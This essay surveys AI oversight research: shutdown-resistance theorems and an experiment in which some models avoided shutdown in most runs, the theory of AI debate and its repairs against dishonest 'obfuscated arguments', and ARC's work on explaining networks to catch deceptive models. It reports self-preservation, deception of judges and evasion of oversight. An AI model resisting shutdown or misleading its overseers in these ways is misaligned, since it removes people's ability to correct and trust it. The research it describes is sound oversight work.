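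Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine, for every machine an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever resist correction. The attacker could make a machine run an arbitrary program and resist only if the program finishes, and no general procedure can tell which programs finish. Developers can still check particular machines, and Nayebi shows that they can do so efficiently over a limited period.

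These theorems may not describe today's systems at all. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Developers can test whether a model accepts shutdown without knowing what rule it follows, although the result may depend heavily on the instructions. In an experiment Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three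 leading models by also explaining how to comply.

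## What did counterexamples do to the theory of AI debate?

Critics of the off-switch game mostly disputed what people had inferred from its theorem, not the theorem itself. Debate, the proposal to train AI systems by having them argue against each other, has changed much more in response to criticism. Since 2018, its supporters have rewritten its rules, proved new theorems under new conditions, and corrected one false theorem.

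### What can a weak judge decide?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system wins exactly when the other loses.

Suppose a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person only has to judge the last point in dispute, not compare every destination. The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this was true in a particular setting, but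 they supported the idea with a theorem.

The theorem replaces the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question q. If a single adviser suggests an x and H checks it, the judge can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x),

or whether any x passes the check. These questions make up the class NP. If a second adviser may raise an objection y, the judge can settle

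∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or whether some proposal survives every objection. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

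Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and at least one of her two numbers must be wrong. If she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, Bob picks the upper half, which contains 10. She then has to divide that range the same way. After about seven rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the same debate takes about 1,000 rounds, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers to count.

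Bob must always know which half contains the lie. He can count the primes up to 100, but for numbers of 1,000 binary digits the best method Irving and colleagues knew would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. This difficulty doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies and didn't expect real systems to be that powerful.

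In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a classifier that otherwise couldn't see the picture. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them, so the judge had reliable evidence, which a debate in words may not provide.

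### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers changed the rules in response. One new rule let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since.

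A dishonest debater could also gain by overstating a probability. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the dishonest debater can put it at 99.99%, and 98% of the time this will look like the better forecast. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by the probability they had given to the correct answer. With a logarithmic score, the average penalty is about 0.10 for the honest forecast and about 0.18 for the dishonest one, because the penalty for being wrong after claiming 99.99% is so large.

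These repairs were the kind Builder makes, but they didn't help with what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither knows which. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random will miss it 95% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would pass every check, but a dishonest opponent could still claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

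For example, some tests can prove that a large number has factors without finding them. Alice can still claim that it has none, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and claim that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong but would have to factor the number to say where. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and proving that factors exist is easy. They worried more about their physics questions, which involved things like an iceberg and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct, for every one of these questions, an obfuscated argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The debater repeatedly chooses a subclaim that sounds reasonable and would support the answer, without knowing whether it is true, and so doesn't know where the flaw is either.

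The 2018 theorem is still true, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The obfuscated argument is a heuristic falsifier, which refutes the informal claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also exposes a hidden lemma, that a debater who knows a conclusion is false can find the step that makes it false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that without this lemma, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what a single adviser could, namely conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins.

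The researchers considered banning arguments of this kind, which would have been monster-barring. But the honest arguments were also long, and one wrong step could undermine them too. The researchers partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each reached about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. Banning long arguments would therefore have excluded much of what debate was meant to handle.

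They thought people could still trust an argument if it was small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". In 2020 this was a retreat to safe cases, like Beta's retreat to convex solids. Both kinds of argument later became the subject of a theorem.

### Writing out the whole argument

The first of these theorems covers arguments that a debater can write out in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning. Her opponent, Bob, reads all of it and points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step.

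If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs to do work proportional to at most T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. Because the honest debater reads every step and can recognise a false one, it wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a second theorem for a judge whose answers are partly random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one as badly designed. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the researchers ask a sample of people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

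This works only if small errors don't build up too much. The theorem assumes that changing the probability of each human answer by at most ε changes the probability of the final result by less than Kε, for some number K. If K is 1,000, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in each answer could reverse the result, whereas if K is 5, the same error would change the result's probability by less than half a percentage point. The number of human judgements grows with K², and it is multiplied by large constants. Even with K = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples of the disputed step (192 × 150² × ln 100). Theorists often don't try to keep such constants small, so the theorem is a poor guide to how many samples practical training would need.

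The condition that a person could in principle check the whole argument is a clear case of lemma-incorporation. The proof works only if Bob can find the mistake. He may be unable to when the argument is obfuscated, and the condition ensures that he can. But the condition also gives up most of what made the 2018 result striking, which was that the judge could rely on an exponentially large argument even though nobody had written out more than one branch of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether some intermediate model could recover part of this without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

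### Letting Bob be unsure

Two years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to arguments that the debaters write out only in part. Bob no longer has to find the false step. A round of the new debate goes like this:

1. Alice divides the claim under discussion into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the various combinations of true and false subclaims are, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
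3. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Bob makes an error if his probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next or disagree with the person's judgement. Alice earns a reward if she has predicted the direction of his error.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument made of 100 subclaims, all of which have to be true. One is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives the main claim a probability of 0% and every subclaim 99%, which is consistent. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she will probably choose a true subclaim and gain very little, because Bob's probability for it is only one percentage point too low.

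But Bob could say exactly the same about a sound argument. If all 100 subclaims are true, he is completely wrong about the conclusion and still only one point out on each subclaim. The theorem therefore requires the honest Alice to use a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρε whenever P(subclaim i wrong) ≤ ε for every i,

however the errors are related. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has ρ = 100, since errors of 1% are enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Now suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies have to be wrong. The argument therefore has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

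With d rounds of division, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim of a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. If ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256. For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward across all questions to at most

P(Alice answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is smaller if Bob has more computing power. An Alice who is right 80% of the time would therefore earn at most 0.8/256 + η. As long as η is small compared with 1/256, training that maximises her reward should favour correct answers.

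Stability has a different role from the condition about diagonals in Euler's formula. If an argument is unstable, the protocol is no less safe, because a suitable Bob still defeats false claims, but it is less useful, because Alice may also lose when she is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that Bob needs only "comparable" computing power to Alice, which is true if the number of subclaims, q, is small and fixed. Their bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2³𐞥, or about 134 million for nine subclaims. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, because it constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. Kappa made the same complaint about the teacher's revised lemma on removing triangles.

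Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Barnes commented that she was impressed by the formalisation but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem, and she said the researchers agreed. An honest debater whose only argument depends on every one of its steps is in much the same position as in 2020.

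### A mistake in the theorem

The main theorem in an early version of the prover-estimator paper was wrong. The computer scientists Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, the problem was the definition of stability. The original definition limited changes in the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others, while the corrected definition limits changes in the probability of each subclaim on its own.

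The redefined term names a condition of the theorem, and the proof needs the new definition, so the change is not monster-barring, though redefining a term after a failure can look like it. In the history of AI debate, this is the closest parallel to Seidel's repair of Cauchy's theorem about series.

An outsider to the field raised a separate problem in *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post that no specialist had checked. The early version had suggested making arguments stable by supporting each subclaim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The post argued that this can fail if the evidence is correlated. Suppose nine studies support a subclaim and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong is about 0.09%. If all nine rely on the same data and would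 be wrong together, the chance is 10%.

This is a local counterexample to the suggested way of achieving stability, which the July 2026 version no longer includes. The corrected definition allows for any correlation, including worse ones than this. For nine studies that all agree, ρ = 9/5, so the chance of a wrong majority could be as high as 18%. The guarantee is weaker than it would be if the studies were independent, but nobody has to establish that they are.

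### From estimates to random checks

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice divides her claim into subclaims and marks each as true or false. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

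To find these probabilities, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights that make the sum over all subclaims as small as possible. This minimum, called the fractional block sensitivity, equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the majority decides. For the claim to be false, she must have marked at least 17 of the 66 wrongly. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity, which is the total weight, is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the claim is false and he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of finding a mistake. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the majority. The sensitivity is then 50, and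 Bob can object that the argument is too fragile.

A false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), this is 1/64, so about 293 debates give a 99% chance of catching it. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate held only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

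Li and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of human judgements needed. Suppose the sensitivity is at least 4 at each of three levels, and the claims at the bottom level are all different. Any method that learns about human judgement only by asking people questions then needs at least 0.8 × 4³, or about 51, judgements to be right 90% of the time. The condition is therefore more than a requirement of their own proof. Using substantially fewer judgements would require some other access to human judgement, and they doubt that anyone could "read the code" behind it.

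In this protocol, Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false or be better than Alice at the subject. He solves a standard optimisation problem and makes a random choice. The appendix to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) makes the related, more general point that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be converted into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees. Li and colleagues cite *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which uses a single prover. In 2018, the argument for a second AI was that it would be clever enough to find the lie, but the theorem no longer depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A second AI may still be useful in practice, since a capable opponent might do better than chance, and recognising that an argument in ordinary language is fragile takes some skill.

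### What the safety case still needs

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on four claims: the game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well, training explores enough strategies, people's judgements are good, and someone solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. Even a perfect theorem about the game would support only the first claim.

The sketch includes a "solution to obfuscated arguments" as a lemma but doesn't specify the solution. This is honest, but critics can't look for a counterexample until someone does. Stability is a more useful condition because people can calculate it for a given argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the safety case had "a lot more holes to fill", including systematic errors in human judgement and debaters who hide information in their subclaims.

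The formal model may also leave out the main reason people need help. All these theorems treat the AI as better than people at computation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts that people haven't, and that theories of oversight should start from that advantage. Barnes and Christiano made a similar distinction in 2020 between step-by-step reasoning, which debate checks, and what models know by generalising from data. An AI might recognise a dangerous chemical from thousands of examples without having an argument it could divide into subclaims. If many important questions are like this, they are a heuristic falsifier for the whole series of theorems, and a better definition of stability won't fix the problem.

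### Progress, or a series of retreats?

Lakatos later proposed a way to judge a theory that its supporters keep revising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that history counted against the rule of giving up a theory once something refutes it, because that rule makes too many good scientists look irrational. He instead judged a research programme, a series of theories whose supporters keep a central idea and revise the assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if the revisions predict something new and at least some of those predictions are confirmed, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the fact.

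For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers saved the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. That assumption also implied where to look, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Blaming an influence that nobody could detect would have explained the same failure but predicted nothing.

The history of stability is the best evidence that debate is progressive. Stability began as a remark about robust arguments and became a condition that one proof needed. It then turned out to equal a quantity that computer scientists had studied for other reasons, and to limit every protocol of a certain kind, although nobody had put that limit into the definition. The 2026 protocol also gives stronger guarantees than its predecessor under the same condition, so this revision did more than exclude a counterexample.

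These discoveries are about mathematics, however, and the programme's central idea is about AI systems and people. The revisions have mostly narrowed the claims about those. The 2018 theorem covered exponentially large arguments. The later theorems cover arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time, and they reduce the checking needed for stable arguments. Each new condition was also a response to a known failure.

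Experiments have provided only modest support. Li and colleagues report some evidence from studies in 2023 and 2024 that debate helps weaker language models judge the answers of others. They also mention a system that learned to write mathematical proofs, in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. That system fits the 2023 theorem fairly well, since Bob can read a written proof from start to finish. It doesn't support the newer idea that stability is what matters, because a proof usually fails if any step does.

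Researchers also trained language models with prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long texts. They reported that it failed, and not merely because the models were too small. They blamed a mismatch between the strategies that the theorem assumes and those that gradient-based training produces. Supporters can correctly reply that the theorem's conditions weren't met, but this is how defenders of a degenerating programme explain away a failure. Training models successfully with the 2026 protocol would be a better reply. Li and colleagues expect that protocol to be easier to train, because each debater has a best strategy that doesn't depend on the other's, but their paper contains no experiments.

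So far, the mathematics looks progressive by Lakatos's standard, but the proposal for training AI doesn't. The theory does make one prediction the 2018 version didn't. If two sets of questions are equally hard for the judge, debate should work better on the set where many pieces of evidence support each answer than on the one where every step is essential. Researchers could test this with existing models, using questions with known answers.

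## Can an informal belief about neural networks be replaced by a conjecture that could be proved false?

Debate can only check knowledge that an AI can put into an argument. ARC is instead working on ways to calculate a network's behavior from its internal parameters. The idea grew out of the latent-knowledge problem, where Breaker had defeated the strategies that judged a reporter only by its answers. ARC wanted to know why a network gives an answer. If the camera shows the diamond for one reason during training and for another reason later, something may be wrong even though the pictures look the same.

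*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), divides this plan into three parts: say exactly what an explanation is, find explanations for important behaviour, and check whether a particular instance of the behaviour happened because of the explanation. All three assume that explanations exist. ARC's researchers believed this, but some of the people they talked to didn't, and the claim was too vague to argue about easily. A failure story doesn't help, because it describes how a particular scheme could fail. ARC therefore tried to turn its belief into a mathematical conjecture, though Christiano still uses failure stories to show why the work matters.

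### Estimating by presuming independence

ARC uses "explanation" to mean a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone finds a reason not to. Suppose we want to count the pairs of primes up to 100 that differ by two, like 11 and 13. There are 25 primes up to 100, so a randomly chosen number n in that range has a ¼ chance of being prime. If we treat whether n is prime and whether n + 2 is prime as independent, we expect about 100 × ¼ × ¼ ≈ 6 pairs.

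But if n is odd, so is n + 2. Of the 50 odd numbers, 24 are prime, which raises the estimate to 50 × (24/50)² ≈ 11.5. Multiples of three require a second correction, because every pair of primes that differ by two, except 3 and 5, lies on either side of a multiple of six. There are 16 such positions, from (5, 7) to (95, 97), and 23 of the 32 numbers in them are prime, which lowers the estimate to 16 × (23/32)² ≈ 8.3. The true number is 7, or 8 if we include 3 and 5.

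Each step used a fact about how numbers divide, not a random sample of pairs. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, though, the estimate was provisional. The first correction nearly doubled it, and the second removed more than half of that increase. Mathematicians often reason like this. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) credits Terence Tao with stating the principle in 2012, when he used it to argue that the ABC conjecture, a famous unproved claim, is probably true.

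Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether an algorithm could follow the same rules. It would take a quantity and arguments about it, and return an estimate, accepting the good arguments and ignoring spurious ones. They listed conditions such an algorithm should meet and described a simple but inadequate candidate. They left the main question open.

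### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were threes, instead of the expected 10%, he would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof. Nobody could refute this principle as it stands, because its defenders could always reply that the reason hasn't been found yet.

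The Alignment Research Center formulated a version about circuits in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in the center's 2025 *A computational no-coincidence principle*. A circuit takes a string of 3n zeros and ones and outputs a string of the same length. It is reversible, meaning every gate can be run backwards, so two different inputs never give the same output. A circuit C has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

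The conjecture is that there exists a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and reads a circuit together with a proposed explanation, such that:

1. for every circuit with the property, V accepts some explanation whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit; and
2. for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

The property is surprising because a circuit that shuffles strings like a random permutation would be very unlikely to have it. For n = 3, the circuit has 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, and 64 of them end in three zeros. Under random shuffling, each of those 64 has about a 1 in 8 chance of a hit, meaning an output that also ends in three zeros, so we expect eight hits. If the hits are independent, the chance of none is (7/8)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0002, which is roughly e⁻⁸. In general, we expect 2ⁿ hits, and the chance of none is about exp(−2ⁿ). This is itself a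 heuristic argument that presumes independence.

One chance in a few thousand isn't outrageous, and some circuits of that size would have the property by luck. For n = 20, the chance falls to about exp(−1,048,576). Neyman suggests making random circuits from n² layers of n gates, with each gate acting on three wires. For n = 20, there are fewer than exp(161,000) such circuits, so if they all behaved like random permutations, we would expect none of them to have the property.

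Some circuits do have the property. One flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. "It flips every bit" is a short explanation that V could easily check. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure of this kind, though it may be much harder to describe.

V is allowed to wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. For these, the expected number of different hits on the scrambled part is only 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1, so the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the ones that have the property, and nothing obvious distinguishes them from the rest. It can accept them all, because very few random circuits leave n bits alone. If V had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that whenever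 short, checkable proofs can establish that something exists, they can also establish that it doesn't when that is the case. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think this is false.

### What would refute it?

Like Christiano's hope for a safe algorithm, the conjecture says that something exists, so to refute it a critic has to prove that every fast verifier either misses some circuit with the property or accepts too many random ones. A single circuit isn't enough to show that even one verifier fails in the first way, because "polynomial" doesn't limit the length of the explanation for any particular circuit. The critic needs an infinite sequence of circuits whose explanations grow faster than any polynomial.

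A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that nobody could ever establish such a counterexample, because a proof that all the circuits in the series have the property could serve as a short explanation for each of them. Neyman replied that this applies only to a critic who exhibits the circuits. A critic might instead prove that each verifier must miss some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

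If the conjecture is true, ARC thinks it could probably be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, because ARC expects that nobody can rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. ARC still hopes to find a particular verifier that probably works.

Another way to challenge the conjecture would be to show that the property isn't rare. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, wrote that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits had the property. He thinks this is unlikely because computer scientists already conjecture that such circuits look like random permutations.

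ARC discarded several earlier versions. The first was about counting triangles in a random network of points. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and any two points in different groups have a 1% chance of being linked. The expected number of triangles is 10,000³ × 0.01³, or a million, so a network with vastly more would be an outrageous coincidence. This version turned out to be true, but only because the setting was too simple to be interesting.

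The next version concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 for every input. A verifier could succeed without any explanation by trying a few inputs, and many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output. A third version fixed the first problem but not the second. In each case, the formal statement had failed to capture the informal belief, which remained unrefuted, so the failures were heuristic falsifiers in Lakatos's sense.

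Outsiders have also tried to refute the conjecture. In *refuting NCP*, awestover proposed counterexamples to some early versions, then added a note that they "don't count". *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. These might be easier to refute, and refuting one would show that either the conjecture or the assumption is false.

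There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reported that small circuits chosen at random from those with the property had obvious structure that explained it, but the conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow. He also said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

A critic in the same comments thought that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them, and that any formal system of heuristic arguments would leave some truths unexplained. Hilton replied that ARC doesn't expect a reason for every coincidence. If it takes 10 bits to pick out a case, there are 1,024 cases, and about ten of them will have a feature that occurs 1% of the time. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to turn up by chance among all the available cases. The critic was not persuaded. But V only has to detect that a circuit is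 unusual in a way that might give it the property, not establish that the circuit has it. A circuit built to encode some unprovable truth would probably look unusual.

### Which belief would a refutation damage?

ARC wants to explain why a trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a random one. It believes an explanation exists because it believes all surprising mathematical structure has one. A note at the top of another copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls the paper's conjecture at least partly "load-bearing" for ARC's agenda, though ARC hadn't worked on it directly for a while. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

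ARC also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for one. If so, we would learn more about the informal belief from a refutation than from a proof. But the refutation might depend on bizarre circuits that training would never produce. Developers don't need an explanation for every possible circuit, so ARC could then restrict the conjecture to trained networks. This would be lemma-incorporation if someone could say what about training makes networks explainable, and merely exception-barring if not.

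### Competing with random samples

In 2025, ARC turned to a goal that is easier to test. Suppose developers have a detector that labels an AI's outputs as catastrophic or not, and they want to train the AI until catastrophes are extremely rare. If they estimated the rate by running the AI on random inputs, they would need an enormous number of runs to see even one catastrophe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the detector raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance from samples alone would take about 10¹⁸ of them, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

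ARC's general claim, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network there should be an estimator that takes a network's parameters and a short explanation of their structure, and estimates the network's average output. Its average squared error must be no greater than that of sampling with 1/ε² runs, and it must take no more than a constant multiple of the time those runs take. If ε = 0.01, for example, the comparison is with 10,000 runs.

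ARC's first statement of the principle had a loophole because the explanation could contain the answer. The revised version requires the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, so a single answer written in advance is of little use.

The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, its estimates must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on the hundred inputs that someone checks. An ordinary sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, unless it had an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. This caution is needed because a deceptive AI might behave well on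 every input anyone tries.

ARC's main method follows a probability distribution through the network instead of running the network on any inputs. It starts with statistics about the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, works out the same statistics for the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. For example, if the input to a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. Estimating that average from 100 random samples would give a typical error of about 0.06.

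The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results from 2026 for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network, with random parameters. For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² for a comparable error, under certain conditions on ε. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases, they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

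The method did even better on rare events. A million samples have only about a 1% chance of including an event with a probability of one in 100 million. The method's estimates for events this rare were sometimes within 30% of the true probability, and it used about as much arithmetic as sampling would.

People can check these successes by running both methods. But the networks were untrained, and the advantage is in the number of arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise it for their hardware. They also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was no better than ordinary training. According to AIcrowd, a company that runs competitions, the methods of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) break down as networks get deeper. In ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*,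 the two organisations offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has competitive methods for some other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three, including estimating how much of a space lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set. For trained networks, ARC had reported only partial progress by late 2025, on a two-layer case in which training changes only the second layer.

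Years of failing to find an estimator wouldn't refute the matching sampling principle, but they would be evidence against it. ARC can now fail visibly on one type of network after another, which was hardly possible when it aimed to explain networks in general.

### What can't be explained?

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. ARC supported him in writing *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* and recommended his posts to its readers. He thought a formal language for heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC had made little progress towards one. His colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, much higher than his own estimate.

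His greatest worry was about facts that a network has picked up from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model has to accept some facts like this without explaining them. But then someone might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as one of these facts, and a deceptive model would go undetected.

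Matolcsi also doubted that the search for explanations would stop at the right point. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. If the search is rewarded for finding that connection, it may use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything relevant to deception.

One of ARC's researchers replied that they had hoped to put off the question of brute facts, but conceded that no realistic application could avoid it. In 2026, another researcher, who had returned to ARC, gave answers they called "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". ARC now thinks it should explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chances of winning, more accurately than by playing a set of games against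 the same opponent. ARC allows brute facts only about data from outside the system, and prefers simple ones, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

The researcher also thought that the search no longer has to pick out which facts are worth explaining. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation, about as large as the network itself, that covers all its structure, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by running longer.

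The first reply gives critics a clearer target, because if ARC can't explain a chess program, it can't blame the messiness of the outside world. The researcher acknowledged that it also makes the agenda more ambitious. The claim that misbehaviour can't hide among simple facts about data is still informal, and ARC plans to test it only after it can explain purely computational systems.

A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* complained that ARC had based its whole plan on heuristic arguments with little more than vague associations to support that choice. The results on random networks are a partial answer, since the method comes directly from the 2022 paper, but they don't yet show that it works on networks whose structure comes from training.

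### From a theorem to a safe model

Even if someone proved the no-coincidence conjecture, or found a verifier that convinced everyone, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would still need several more steps to produce a safe AI. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's account from 2026, describes most of them.

| Step | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Surprising behaviour has a short explanation | Formal for reversible circuits, unproved |
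| 2. An estimator uses the explanation to match or beat sampling | Partly informal, because "mechanistic" has no definition; results mainly for random networks |
| 3. Developers find the explanation while training the network | Informal, because nobody knows how to describe structure in general |
| 4. The estimate covers the inputs the AI will meet in use | Informal, apart from simple examples |
| 5. Something defines which behaviour is good or catastrophic | Informal |
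| 6. Developers detect good results that come about for the wrong reasons (optional) | Informal, with no exact conjecture |
| 7. Developers train the AI until the estimated risk is small enough | Depends on the steps above; demonstrated only on a toy task |

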